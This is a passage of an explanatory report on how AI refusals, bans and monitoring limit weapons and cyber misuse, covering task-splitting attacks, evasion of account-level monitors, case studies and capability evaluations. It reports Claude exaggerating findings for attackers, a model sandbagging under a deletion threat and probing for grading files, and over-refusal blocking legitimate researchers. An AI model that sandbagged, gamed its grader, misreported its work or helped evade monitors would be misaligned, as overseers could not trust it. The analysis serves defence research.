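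Marshall and colleagues conclude that developers need a common standard for what to refuse. They argue that a strict model's refusals matter far less if a comparably capable model answers freely. Capability matters here because many of the most permissive models are older or smaller, and their answers may be less useful. BioTIER doesn't grade accuracy, so the 97.5% that six models answered is an upper limit on how much useful information they gave. The team acknowledges that a common standard could also leave every model with the same blind spot.

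The analysis covers whole questions that an attacker asks directly. If every capable model followed a common standard, attackers could not get answers to those questions. They could still split a project into parts, because models following the standard would answer each part.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its programming tool Claude Code to target about thirty organisations around the world for espionage. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), the operation stayed hidden because software outside Claude divided it into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and separate agent sessions carried them out. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from those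 sessions.

Anthropic said a small number of the intrusions succeeded and AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. It also said Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Some outside security specialists doubted the account. Anthropic had published no technical evidence, such as network addresses or samples of the attackers' code, that others could use to confirm it, and critics questioned whether the AI had acted as independently as the company claimed. Anthropic had an interest in appearing vigilant, and perhaps in making its model appear capable. But the report was also embarrassing because it showed that a state-backed group had used the product against real targets before anyone stopped it.

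Even on Anthropic's account, the case doesn't establish uplift. A well-funded espionage group could probably have broken into some of the thirty organisations without Claude, and nobody outside the group knows how much time or money Claude saved it. The case is much better evidence about g, the chance of getting help, because Claude's refusals didn't stop these attackers from getting a lot of help.

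People also split harmful projects without meaning to hide anything, because large projects consist of smaller tasks. In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. According to press reports that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues cite, he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He had not asked how to build a bomb. The reports don't show that the answers made any difference, and he could easily have found some of them with a search engine.

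### Monitoring users over time

A developer can keep a record of each user's requests and check them in combination instead of one at a time. The 2025 study measured how much this helps with a statistic called AUC. This is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful example as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

Llama Guard, an openly available safety filter, had an AUC of 0.71 on single jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of these exact attacks, which real defenders seldom have, raised the figures to 0.89 and 0.76, but split questions were still harder to detect.

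The team then judged users by their message history. Checking each user's most recent messages worked well when half of them were harmful, but failed when harmful messages were rare, because the check no longer included earlier harmful ones. A better method kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages, however old, and had a model read them together. With a larger model as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. False alarms still increased considerably when most of a user's messages were harmless.

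This defence assumes that the developer can connect all the requests to one person. The 2026 study, which Davis Brown also led, examined attackers who spread their work over many accounts. At a modest rate of false alarms, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack split up within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts. It also flagged the single-conversation attacks while the attacker was still trying to gain access, whereas attacks spread across accounts could be almost complete before it flagged anything.

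The defence that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system groups the request with similar ones from other accounts.
3. It keeps the most suspicious requests in each group and adds up their scores.
4. If the total passes a threshold, or the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to block the new one.

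Several mildly suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review that none would trigger alone. In simulated traffic, the system caught attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and barely slowed about 99% of requests. During two months of testing by people who knew exactly how it worked, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar versions of them from different accounts.

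These results come from hacking puzzles mixed with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. A large service has a far higher proportion of harmless traffic, and the system's advantage shrank as that proportion grew. The standard monitor caught nearly all attacks within a single conversation when the team allowed it to flag 5% of harmless sessions. At that rate, a service with a million harmless sessions a day would flag 50,000 of them. A company could use such flags to decide which sessions to examine more closely, but it could hardly ban everyone it flagged.

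*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a monitor no credit for an alarm raised so early that it could only be a guess, or for one raised after the harm is done. Developers also can't give the monitor a complete list of harmful aims to look for, since nobody knows them all in advance.

Monitoring is also weaker when attackers combine models. If someone splits their questions evenly among three companies, no company sees the whole project, and a model running on the attacker's own computer leaves no record with any developer. In the pairings that Jones and colleagues tested, the strong model's developer would have seen only requests for ordinary, secure code. Companies could partly address this by sharing information about suspicious users, but that would raise privacy problems.

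### The knowledge needed to split a project

An attacker who splits up a project needs some idea of what its parts are and must notice when a part is missing or wrong while reassembling it. A novice may be unable to do either. The experiments by Jones and colleagues give some indirect support for this, if the weaker model stands in for an attacker with limited skill. With Claude 3 Opus as the partner in the flawed-code test, Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time, while the smaller Llama 2 13B succeeded 4% of the time.

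Later results suggest that software can supply part of this skill. In the 2025 study, the small model got better at splitting dangerous biology questions after training only on harmless ones, though it still couldn't answer the dangerous ones itself. With o3 as the target, its success rate rose from 52.0% with an earlier method to 68.8% with the improved one, which also used more subquestions. In the 2026 study, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b alone solved none of a set of difficult hacking puzzles. When it directed copies of the stronger GPT-5.2, which weren't given the overall aim, it solved 37% to 40% of them.

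Reassembling the answers is easier in both tests than it would be in a weapons project. A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, and a program can check the solution to a hacking puzzle. Someone working on a pathogen has no such check. They may not learn that an answer was wrong until an experiment fails weeks later, and even then they may be unable to identify the cause. A cyber attacker often finds out within seconds whether a step has worked, so automated splitting should help novices sooner in cyber misuse than in biology. Trained people need it least because they can already break a research project into parts.

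## What refusals do to the people who try to misuse models

Jailbreaking a model, retraining it or splitting a project into harmless parts takes effort, and many people who ask a chatbot about weapons may never try. People who ask openly are also unlikely to be experts. Anthropic regards stated malice as a sign that a user isn't very sophisticated, because skilled users know that developers are watching and can present their work as ordinary research. Unskilled people also far outnumber experts. Righetti estimates that there are more than 100 science and engineering graduates for every person with a doctorate in laboratory biology. A safeguard that stops only clumsy or half-hearted people could therefore still stop most attempts.

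### Withholding, delay and detection

A refusal withholds help if the person has no other source for the answer or gives up before finding one. If they keep trying, the refusal still slows them down, which Clymer and colleagues treat as the main effect of safeguards. A well-funded team can usually wait out a month's delay, but an angry person may lose their resolve in that time, and the delay gives relatives, suppliers and the police longer to notice something.

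Refused requests also leave a record that can help the developer identify the user who sent them, but only if someone acts on it. In a 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic describes filters that block harmful requests as they arrive, and more powerful ones that look for signs of jailbreaks afterwards.

### The chance of an answer before a ban

Suppose a model answers each hazardous request with probability p, and the developer bans the account after a refusal with probability b. A refusal without a ban changes nothing, and the person tries again. The sequence therefore ends in either an answer or a ban, and the chance that the answer comes first is

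**p / [p + (1 − p) × b]**

If p is 5% and b is 10%, the chance of getting an answer is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%. Without bans, someone who never gave up would eventually get an answer. The table shows how the chance of an answer changes with p and b.

| Refusal rate | 1% chance of a ban per refusal | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 84% | 34% | 10% |
| 99% | 50% | 9% | 2% |

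At a refusal rate of 95%, raising the chance of a ban from 10% to 50% helps about as much as raising the refusal rate to 99%. A developer could therefore improve its protection considerably without changing its refusal rate.

Bans matter most for people who keep trying after a refusal. If half of the remaining users gave up after each refusal, only 9.5% of users would ever get an answer from a model that refuses 95% of the time and bans nobody. Adding a 10% chance of a ban after each refusal would lower this only to 8.7%. If users never gave up, the same bans would lower the share who get an answer from 100% to 34%.

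Bans also matter more for long projects. With 19 refusals per answer and a tenth of refusals leading to bans, someone who needs 20 answers will lose 38 accounts on average. The chance of getting all 20 from a single account is less than one in a billion.

New accounts undo much of this. The chance of at least one answer rises from 34% with one account to 57% with two and 88% with five. If the developer recognises the returning user and bans them after half of their refusals, a second account raises the chance only to 41%. The time a user loses to bans depends on how hard new accounts are to get. If each replacement takes three days, 38 bans add nearly four months to a project, but an organisation that buys accounts in bulk loses almost no time. Anthropic accuses the developer Moonshot AI of using a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data.

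A second provider with the same two rates has the same effect as a second account. A permissive provider has a much larger effect, because a person who switches to a model that answers most requests, or runs an altered open-weight model, is almost certain to get some kind of answer. The 34% is therefore the chance of getting an answer from one account at one company, and the person's overall chance of finding help may be much higher.

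The formula also assumes that bans are immediate. If a review takes a week, the user can send hundreds of requests in the meantime and keep the answers after being banned. Anthropic disclosed a conventional weapons case in which its safeguards blocked many requests from a group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that works without Claude. The group's one reported field test appears to have failed.

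### Anthropic's five biology cases

The five biology cases in Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 show all three effects in actual use, and their limits. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, and did not claim that any of the researchers intended harm.

| Subject | What Claude or its filters did |
|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Filters blocked the requests for help with a grant application, but Claude later helped edit material from the research |
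| Avian influenza | Filters on the stronger models left the researcher with weaker ones, which helped with planning and data analysis |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | Claude helped build a catalogue of toxins and software for designing new ones, mostly without blocks |
| A bacterial toxin and a viral protein | Claude helped redesign toxins and write progress reports, mostly without blocks |

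The chikungunya case is good evidence that blocking a request can lead to detection. The grant application proposed research that could make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and a military institute was to carry it out. After a filter blocked the request in May 2026, Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and other AI companies.

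The case is weaker evidence of delay. The platform's operator regained access within days, and its developer had the software send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the user had described the task as a way to reduce over-refusal. The research continued, and nobody outside the project knows how much the block slowed it.

In the influenza case, refusals reduced the quality of the help. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. Anthropic is judging its own product, but the estimate is plausible because neither model could do expert-level biology. In the risk formula, g was high because the researcher got plenty of answers, but u was low because those answers were worth less than a stronger model's would have been.

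The filters had little effect on the other three projects. The orthopoxvirus application was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. In the toxin cases, Anthropic says the filter worked as intended, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential and the scientists were studying new compounds. Refusing every question about known weapons would have made no difference to their work. Anthropic banned both accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, so the bans don't show that its biology safeguards would have caught the same work in a permitted country.

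The physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that no law required the company to act. She writes that Anthropic "blocked five concerning chats," which overstates what the filters stopped, since Claude did substantial work in at least three of the cases.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The argument for refusals is strongest for novices, but all five cases involve working scientists who kept going, so the cases can't show how many novices gave up after one refusal.

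### ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and pathogens

The hundreds of ChatGPT users whose questions the Wall Street Journal reported on may be closer to that group. The Journal published its investigation on 25 July 2026, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026).

Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, reports that OpenAI told the Journal most of the questions were about poisons. Others were about pathogens. According to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, ChatGPT answered questions about spreading a pathogen through the air and about a measles virus that could resist the vaccine. ChatGPT also gave detailed instructions for making the toxin ricin. Some answers were simple enough for someone with high school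 biology, and specialists who reviewed the conversations judged some answers "deadly accurate".

Refusals did not stop some of these users from getting help. Detection worked better, because OpenAI found and banned the accounts. It did not report the users to the authorities, and US law doesn't require it to. According to Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, one user who received instructions for making ricin later mentioned killing his parents. After a ban, such a user still has the instructions and can open an account elsewhere.

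OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It says it refers conversations to law enforcement when it judges the danger credible and real, and that its safeguards have become "significantly stronger". These claims may be true, but they don't show how many of the hundreds of users got a useful answer before they were banned, or how many similar users OpenAI missed.

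The users' intentions are also unclear. People put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the Journal could not tell whether those were real attempts or tests. The published accounts don't link any of the conversations to an attack. They also don't give the number of refusals, so nobody can calculate an answer rate from "hundreds". Since most of the questions were about poisons, better refusals might have prevented an ordinary murder without changing the risk of a catastrophe much.

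### The cost to legitimate work

OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that the models should not say "no" too often, because this would obstruct health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want fewer refusals, but the concern is real. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. The article's brief mention of the case includes no date or reply from Anthropic, and doesn't describe what the researchers asked or whether the block delayed their response. Over-refusal could lead to deaths in such a case, but there is no evidence that it did in this one.

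*Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a researcher's first-hand account of trying ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek as guides to designing a vaccine. The researcher was responding to the Nigerian government's call for Lassa fever vaccine research. The post accepts that the safeguards are important but asks whether models could somehow recognise good intentions.

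Over-refusal does more harm when refusals can lead to bans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about a third of the benign prompts in RefusalBench, so a scientist who sent it 30 similar requests could expect about ten refusals. If each refusal carried a 10% chance of a ban, the scientist would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of losing the account. Developers therefore can't ban people just for being refused often. They have to review what each person asked, which takes time and lets some harmful users keep using the model.

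Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Such a programme would have spared the CDC researchers if they had enrolled before the outbreak. It is a less complete answer to the five cases, because the influenza researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context and might have passed a check of credentials alone.

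### What the logs leave out

Company records cover only the misuse that the company detects. Anthropic found the 832 accounts in its study of cyber misuse through automated safeguards and its own investigations. They were a subset of the accounts it banned, chosen because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. An attacker whose activity looked like ordinary programming would be missing from the study.

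Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model, 900 of them clumsily and 100 carefully, and the developer catches and bans 80% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the careful ones. Of the 730 people banned, only 10 are careful. Careful users are 10% of the people misusing the model but 1.4% of those banned, so anyone who judged misuse by the bans would think careful users are much rarer than they are. A rise in bans is also hard to interpret, because it could mean more misuse or better detection.

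Some misuse comes to light only after an attack, as the Las Vegas bomber's use of ChatGPT did. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also describes a 16-year-old in Finland who used a chatbot for months to refine an attack plan before stabbing three classmates. Neither case involved a biological or chemical weapon, but both show that a person can get help from a chatbot and then carry out an attack.

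Logs would be more useful if developers published how many people stopped after a refusal, how many came back under another name, and how many useful answers people received before being banned. Even then, someone who appears in one company's records to have been deterred might have moved to another chatbot.

### Why an absence of attacks proves little

Nobody is known to have caused a catastrophe with a chatbot's help, and it is tempting to credit refusals for this. But such attacks would be rare even if refusals did nothing. Take Righetti's yearly estimates for a lone actor's epidemic, 0.15% today and 1.0% with an unrestricted AI coach, and suppose that the coach's refusals removed either all of the added risk or none of it. The chance of three years without an attack would be

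**0.9985³ ≈ 99.6% if the refusals worked perfectly, and 0.99³ ≈ 97.0% if they did nothing**

Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should be only 50.6% confident in the refusals after three years without an attack. Reaching 95% confidence at these rates would take about 340 such years. That figure depends on Righetti's very uncertain estimates, but no plausible estimates would let a developer validate a refusal rate within a model's lifetime.

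A period without attacks could have explanations other than refusals. Few people may have tried, they may have failed in the laboratory, or the model may have lacked the information they needed. An attack would also be ambiguous evidence, since the attacker might have used another company's model or no AI at all. Poisonings and computer intrusions are common enough that researchers could look for changes after a developer tightens its safeguards. The results would be better evidence about everyday crime than about pandemics, because causing a pandemic requires different skills and far more successful steps.

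## Measuring what a model could contribute without refusals

Neither company logs nor the absence of attacks can show how much harm refusals prevent, so developers also test what an attacker could get from a model if every safeguard failed. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Ideally, testers run them with refusals removed, which sets g in the risk formula to 1.

A developer can use a low score to rule out a risk, but a high score only leaves the risk open. As models improved, researchers moved from factual questions to tasks that resemble what an attacker would have to do.

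### Questions about facts and laboratory problems

WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Glukhov and colleagues used to measure leaked information, mostly tests recall. Its questions cover knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that a weapons project would build on, but they leave out anything too sensitive to publish. A high score therefore shows that a model knows the surrounding science, but making a weapon requires knowing more than that.

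LAB-Bench tests research skills such as searching the literature, interpreting figures, understanding protocols and working with DNA sequences. Marshall and colleagues point out that it measures scientific usefulness as well as risk, so a model that is good for vaccine research will also score well.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to practical laboratory work, because its questions are about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select every correct one and no incorrect ones. Random guessing succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements (1 in 2⁴) and 0.1% of the time with ten. This strict marking also makes good models look worse than they are. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would get only 66% of the four-statement questions right (0.9⁴) and 35% of the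 ten-statement ones (0.9¹⁰).

In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude had risen from below the expert baseline on this test to comfortably above it within a year, even though the experts had answered questions in their own specialities. Open-weight models have now also passed the expert baseline. Reflection AI gave 13 of them the VCT questions that don't need images, along with three other SecureBio tests. The expert column shows a score at or slightly above a typical expert's.

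| Test | Subject | Experts | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | Written answers to advanced research problems | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| VCT, text only | Virology troubleshooting | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 31% | 61.0% (Beam) |

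A test is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. None of these four tests is saturated, but none still provides reassuring evidence that experts know more than the leading models. On the pathogen test, the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%, and the top five were within one percentage point of each other.

Chemistry has far fewer tests. For biology, Reflection used the four above, two agent tasks, a refusal benchmark and a small trial with people. For chemistry, it reported scores on only one test, the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP. The models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, with no expert score for comparison. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer should score

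**25% + 75% × the share of answers it knows**

The lowest score then corresponds to knowing about 45% of the answers, and the highest to about 71%. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 62.4%, and Reflection concludes that Beam's chemical knowledge is at the level of publicly available science. That may be right, but the test included only publishable questions, so it could hardly have revealed knowledge beyond that level.

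### Tasks for agents

A model that knows how to do something may still fail when it has to carry out many steps. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, gave eight models software tools and three tasks:

- Fragment Design: divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a company could make and a laboratory could join.
- Screening Evasion: disguise the pieces so that the safety checks on DNA orders miss them.
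- Liquid Handling Robot: write the code for a laboratory robot that joins the pieces.

Together these cover part of a path to a hazardous DNA sequence, though the first and third are also ordinary research. The researchers gave partial credit and excluded refused attempts from the models' scores.

| Task | Experts' mean score | Models' scores | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 58% |
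| Screening Evasion | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 100% |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 10% |

The experts were biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience and had up to five hours per task. The comparison probably favors the models. The experts had to write Python programs for design work that they would normally do by hand or with a dedicated tool, and they lost points for programming errors. The team had also revised the instructions given to the models several times to improve the models' results. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the format may have held the experts back.

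Fragment Design is now close to saturated. In Reflection's tests, three of the 13 open-weight models passed on every attempt, and 11 solved all ten sequences at least once. Screening Evasion is still difficult. Kimi K3 had the highest average, 46.2%, under a grading method different from the table's. Beam averaged 27.9%, but its best attempt at each sequence averaged 51.6%. An attacker can also try several times, but needs a way to recognise the best attempt.

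### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent carries out an attack from start to finish. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), experts build each range as a chain of computers, services and weaknesses that an attacker must work through in order. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and represents a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations.

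AISI later built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical time and cost of a run, and Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) gives the number of runs.

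| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes out of twelve are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), but either way the range can't distinguish between these two models. The institute had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive said they had expected it to last much longer.

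On other cyber tests, models still score well below the maximum. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports results on FrontierCyber, a test in which models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any of the Elite challenges. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels may be a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for models.

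### How refusals distort capability scores

Most tests give no marks for a refusal. If a model refuses some of the questions, then

**measured score = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy on the questions it answers**

A model that would score 60% on the pathogen test without refusals would score 30% if it refused half of the questions. That is just below the expert figure of 31%, so the model would look less capable than a typical expert even though it is about twice as accurate.

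Refusals slightly lowered Beam's score on World-Class Biology in Reflection's tests. Beam scored 37.9% and refused 4.9% of the time, so its accuracy when it answered was 0.379 / 0.951, or about 39.9%. On the other three knowledge tests, Reflection counted refusals as wrong answers and didn't report them separately. Refusals can lower a score much more than this, and the released gpt-oss-120b scored zero on OpenAI's questions about creating biological threats only because it refused to answer.

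Liu and colleagues left refusals out of the average, which avoids mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 58% of its attempts at Fragment Design and scored a perfect 1.00 on the rest. Counting the refusals as failures would have given it 0.42.

This correction doesn't help if the model refuses everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at Screening Evasion, so these results don't show how well they would have done. Because these models have no score on that task, the claim in the paper's abstract that all the tested agents beat the median expert on all three tasks can't be true of them.

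The attempts a model does not refuse may be unrepresentative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused half of its attempts at Fragment Design and scored 0.70 on the rest, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused none and scored 0.96. The newer model may be worse at this task, or the attempts it did not refuse may have been harder. It may also have given weaker answers than it could have on some of them, without openly refusing.

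Multiple-choice tests let testers get around refusals. For the WMDP chemistry questions, Reflection calculated the probability each model gave to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and took the most probable letter as the answer instead of asking for a written reply. A model can't refuse under this method, but the tester needs access to those probabilities, and the method doesn't work for tasks that take hours and many steps.

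### Helpful-only models and the effort to draw out ability

The most direct approach is to test a helpful-only version of the model. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled and warns that the results don't reflect the models' performance in public use. Outside testers need the developer's cooperation to test such a version unless the weights are open. If they remove the refusals themselves, they have to check that the retraining hasn't damaged the model's other abilities, as it did in some of the tampering tests by Hossain and colleagues.

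A model that never refuses can still perform below its full ability. Testers call drawing out that ability "elicitation", and small details can matter a great deal. Reflection found that some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the grading software treat those answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before grading and used the highest reasoning setting available for each model.

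Liu and colleagues saw a larger effect when they tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had done worse in the simulated version, possibly because it didn't always check its own work. In the laboratory, its first code often contained errors, but it corrected the code each time a person showed it the error messages, and all three experiments worked. An attacker could supply the same kind of feedback. AISI likewise expects that better supporting software, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve on the Zero Energy results.

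A model may also give wrong answers on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. Reflection told models that they would be deleted if they showed advanced knowledge, then asked them questions. Beam sandbagged often enough for Reflection to study it, although a second model that monitored Beam detected this with high accuracy. This shows that removing refusals doesn't guarantee an honest attempt, but it doesn't show that Beam's published scores are too low, because ordinary tests contain no such threat.

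A capability score is usually a lower limit on what a determined person could get from the model. The main exceptions are when the model has seen the questions in training or found the answer key. In the ABC-Bench tasks, Beam searched its working environment for files that might contain the grading rules but found none that helped.

### Capability thresholds

Developers increasingly base the strength of their safeguards on what a model can do. A refusal rate would be a poor basis for this decision, because a highly capable model that refuses 99% of hazardous requests may need more safeguards than a weak one that answers them all.

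Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help for experts and the development of new weapons. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because, given the model's test results, it could no longer confidently rule out the first kind of help. It had not shown that the model would provide such help. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic applied equivalent protections to Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026 and judged that the model did not cross CB-2.

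OpenAI uses the levels High and Critical, and treats GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. In September 2026, it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Anews describes the level as the ability to independently develop and carry out new attacks on protected targets. AISI's researchers said the Zero Energy results supported the classification for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

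OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra also refused more requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, 91.5% compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The answer rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, about a fifth of what it had been. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none of its runs on Zero Energy, while Astra succeeded in all of them. A reader who saw only the refusal rates would conclude that Astra was safer, without knowing how much more a successful jailbreak would now let an attacker do.

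Google DeepMind leaves a margin by setting an alert threshold below its critical level. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company added precautions even though it judged the model to be below the critical level.

Reflection compares its models with others instead. It rates Beam as "Limited" in biology, meaning it adds nothing material to what comparable open-weight models already offer, even though Beam beat the expert figure on all four knowledge tests. Under a fixed threshold based on expert performance, the same scores could have called for stronger safeguards. The problem with relative comparison is that each model in a series of open releases can look harmless next to the one before.

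These companies all interpret their own results, which takes more judgement as models approach the top score on the tests. Once a model has passed every available test, the developer can assume the model has crossed the threshold, build a harder test, or argue that the tests were never good evidence of danger.

### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

A safety score can also rise because models are getting better at everything. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined the scores of dozens of models on ordinary benchmarks into one measure of general capability, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed it. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, when the model had only become more capable overall. On WMDP, safety scores instead fell as capability rose, because more capable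 models knew more of the hazardous material.

More recent results suggest that refusal rates depend much less on capability. In Reflection's comparison, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, while none of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%. Those ten included GLM-5.2, which had the best VCT score. This fits the weak link AISI found between scientific reasoning and resistance to attack. These comparisons are narrower than the 2024 analysis and don't repeat it, but they suggest that refusal rates mostly reflect developers' choices.

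### Answering questions and building a weapon

One objection to the biology tests is that even a model that answers every VCT question correctly doesn't supply materials, equipment or practical skill. How worrying a high score is depends on how far correct answers fall short of what an attacker would need.

Suppose a project has three steps that depend on knowledge and two that depend on physical skill, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one. The novice's overall chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A model that raises the chance of completing each knowledge step to 90% raises the overall chance to 0.9³ × 0.5², or about 18%. If the novice has only a 5% chance of completing each physical step, the same model raises the overall chance from about 0.03% to 0.18%. The model would have the same capability score in both cases and would improve the novice's chance about sixfold, but the uplift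 is 15 percentage points in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

Troubleshooting questions reduce the gap a little, since they test knowledge that people usually learn by working in a lab. Automation may reduce it further. A robot running o4-mini-high's code joined pieces of DNA, which sequencing confirmed. But the experiments used a commercial kit and harmless DNA, a person helped throughout, and joining DNA is only one well-documented step. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* cites stronger evidence from trials with human participants, which test the objection directly.

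The gap is narrower in cyber, because breaking into a simulated network takes much the same actions as breaking into a real one, but some gap remains. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security staff responding to alerts, and one important Windows defence was switched off. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. A real attacker would also have to gain initial access and avoid or outpace any defenders, according to AISI's researchers, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

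An attacker doesn't need to succeed reliably, though. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for 59 attempts if the safeguards were off. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of success against a real network, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. Someone trying to grow a virus could not repeat a failed attempt as cheaply. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who might succeed more often by stepping in when the agent got stuck.

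## Uplift studies and what they have found

An uplift trial is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with the model or with only the usual tools, set both groups the same task, and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may already be more skilled or motivated than people who don't.

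Suppose 40 of 100 people succeed with the model and 25 of 100 succeed without it. The uplift is 15 percentage points, which is u in the risk formula for that task and those people if the model refused nothing. Many studies report a ratio instead. The success rate with the model is 1.6 times the rate without it (40/25), and the odds of success (successes divided by failures) are twice as high (40/60 compared with 25/75). All three figures describe the same result, but the odds ratio sounds the most impressive. Ratios also don't show the starting rate, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a rise from 40% to 80% are both a doubling.

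### Written attack plans

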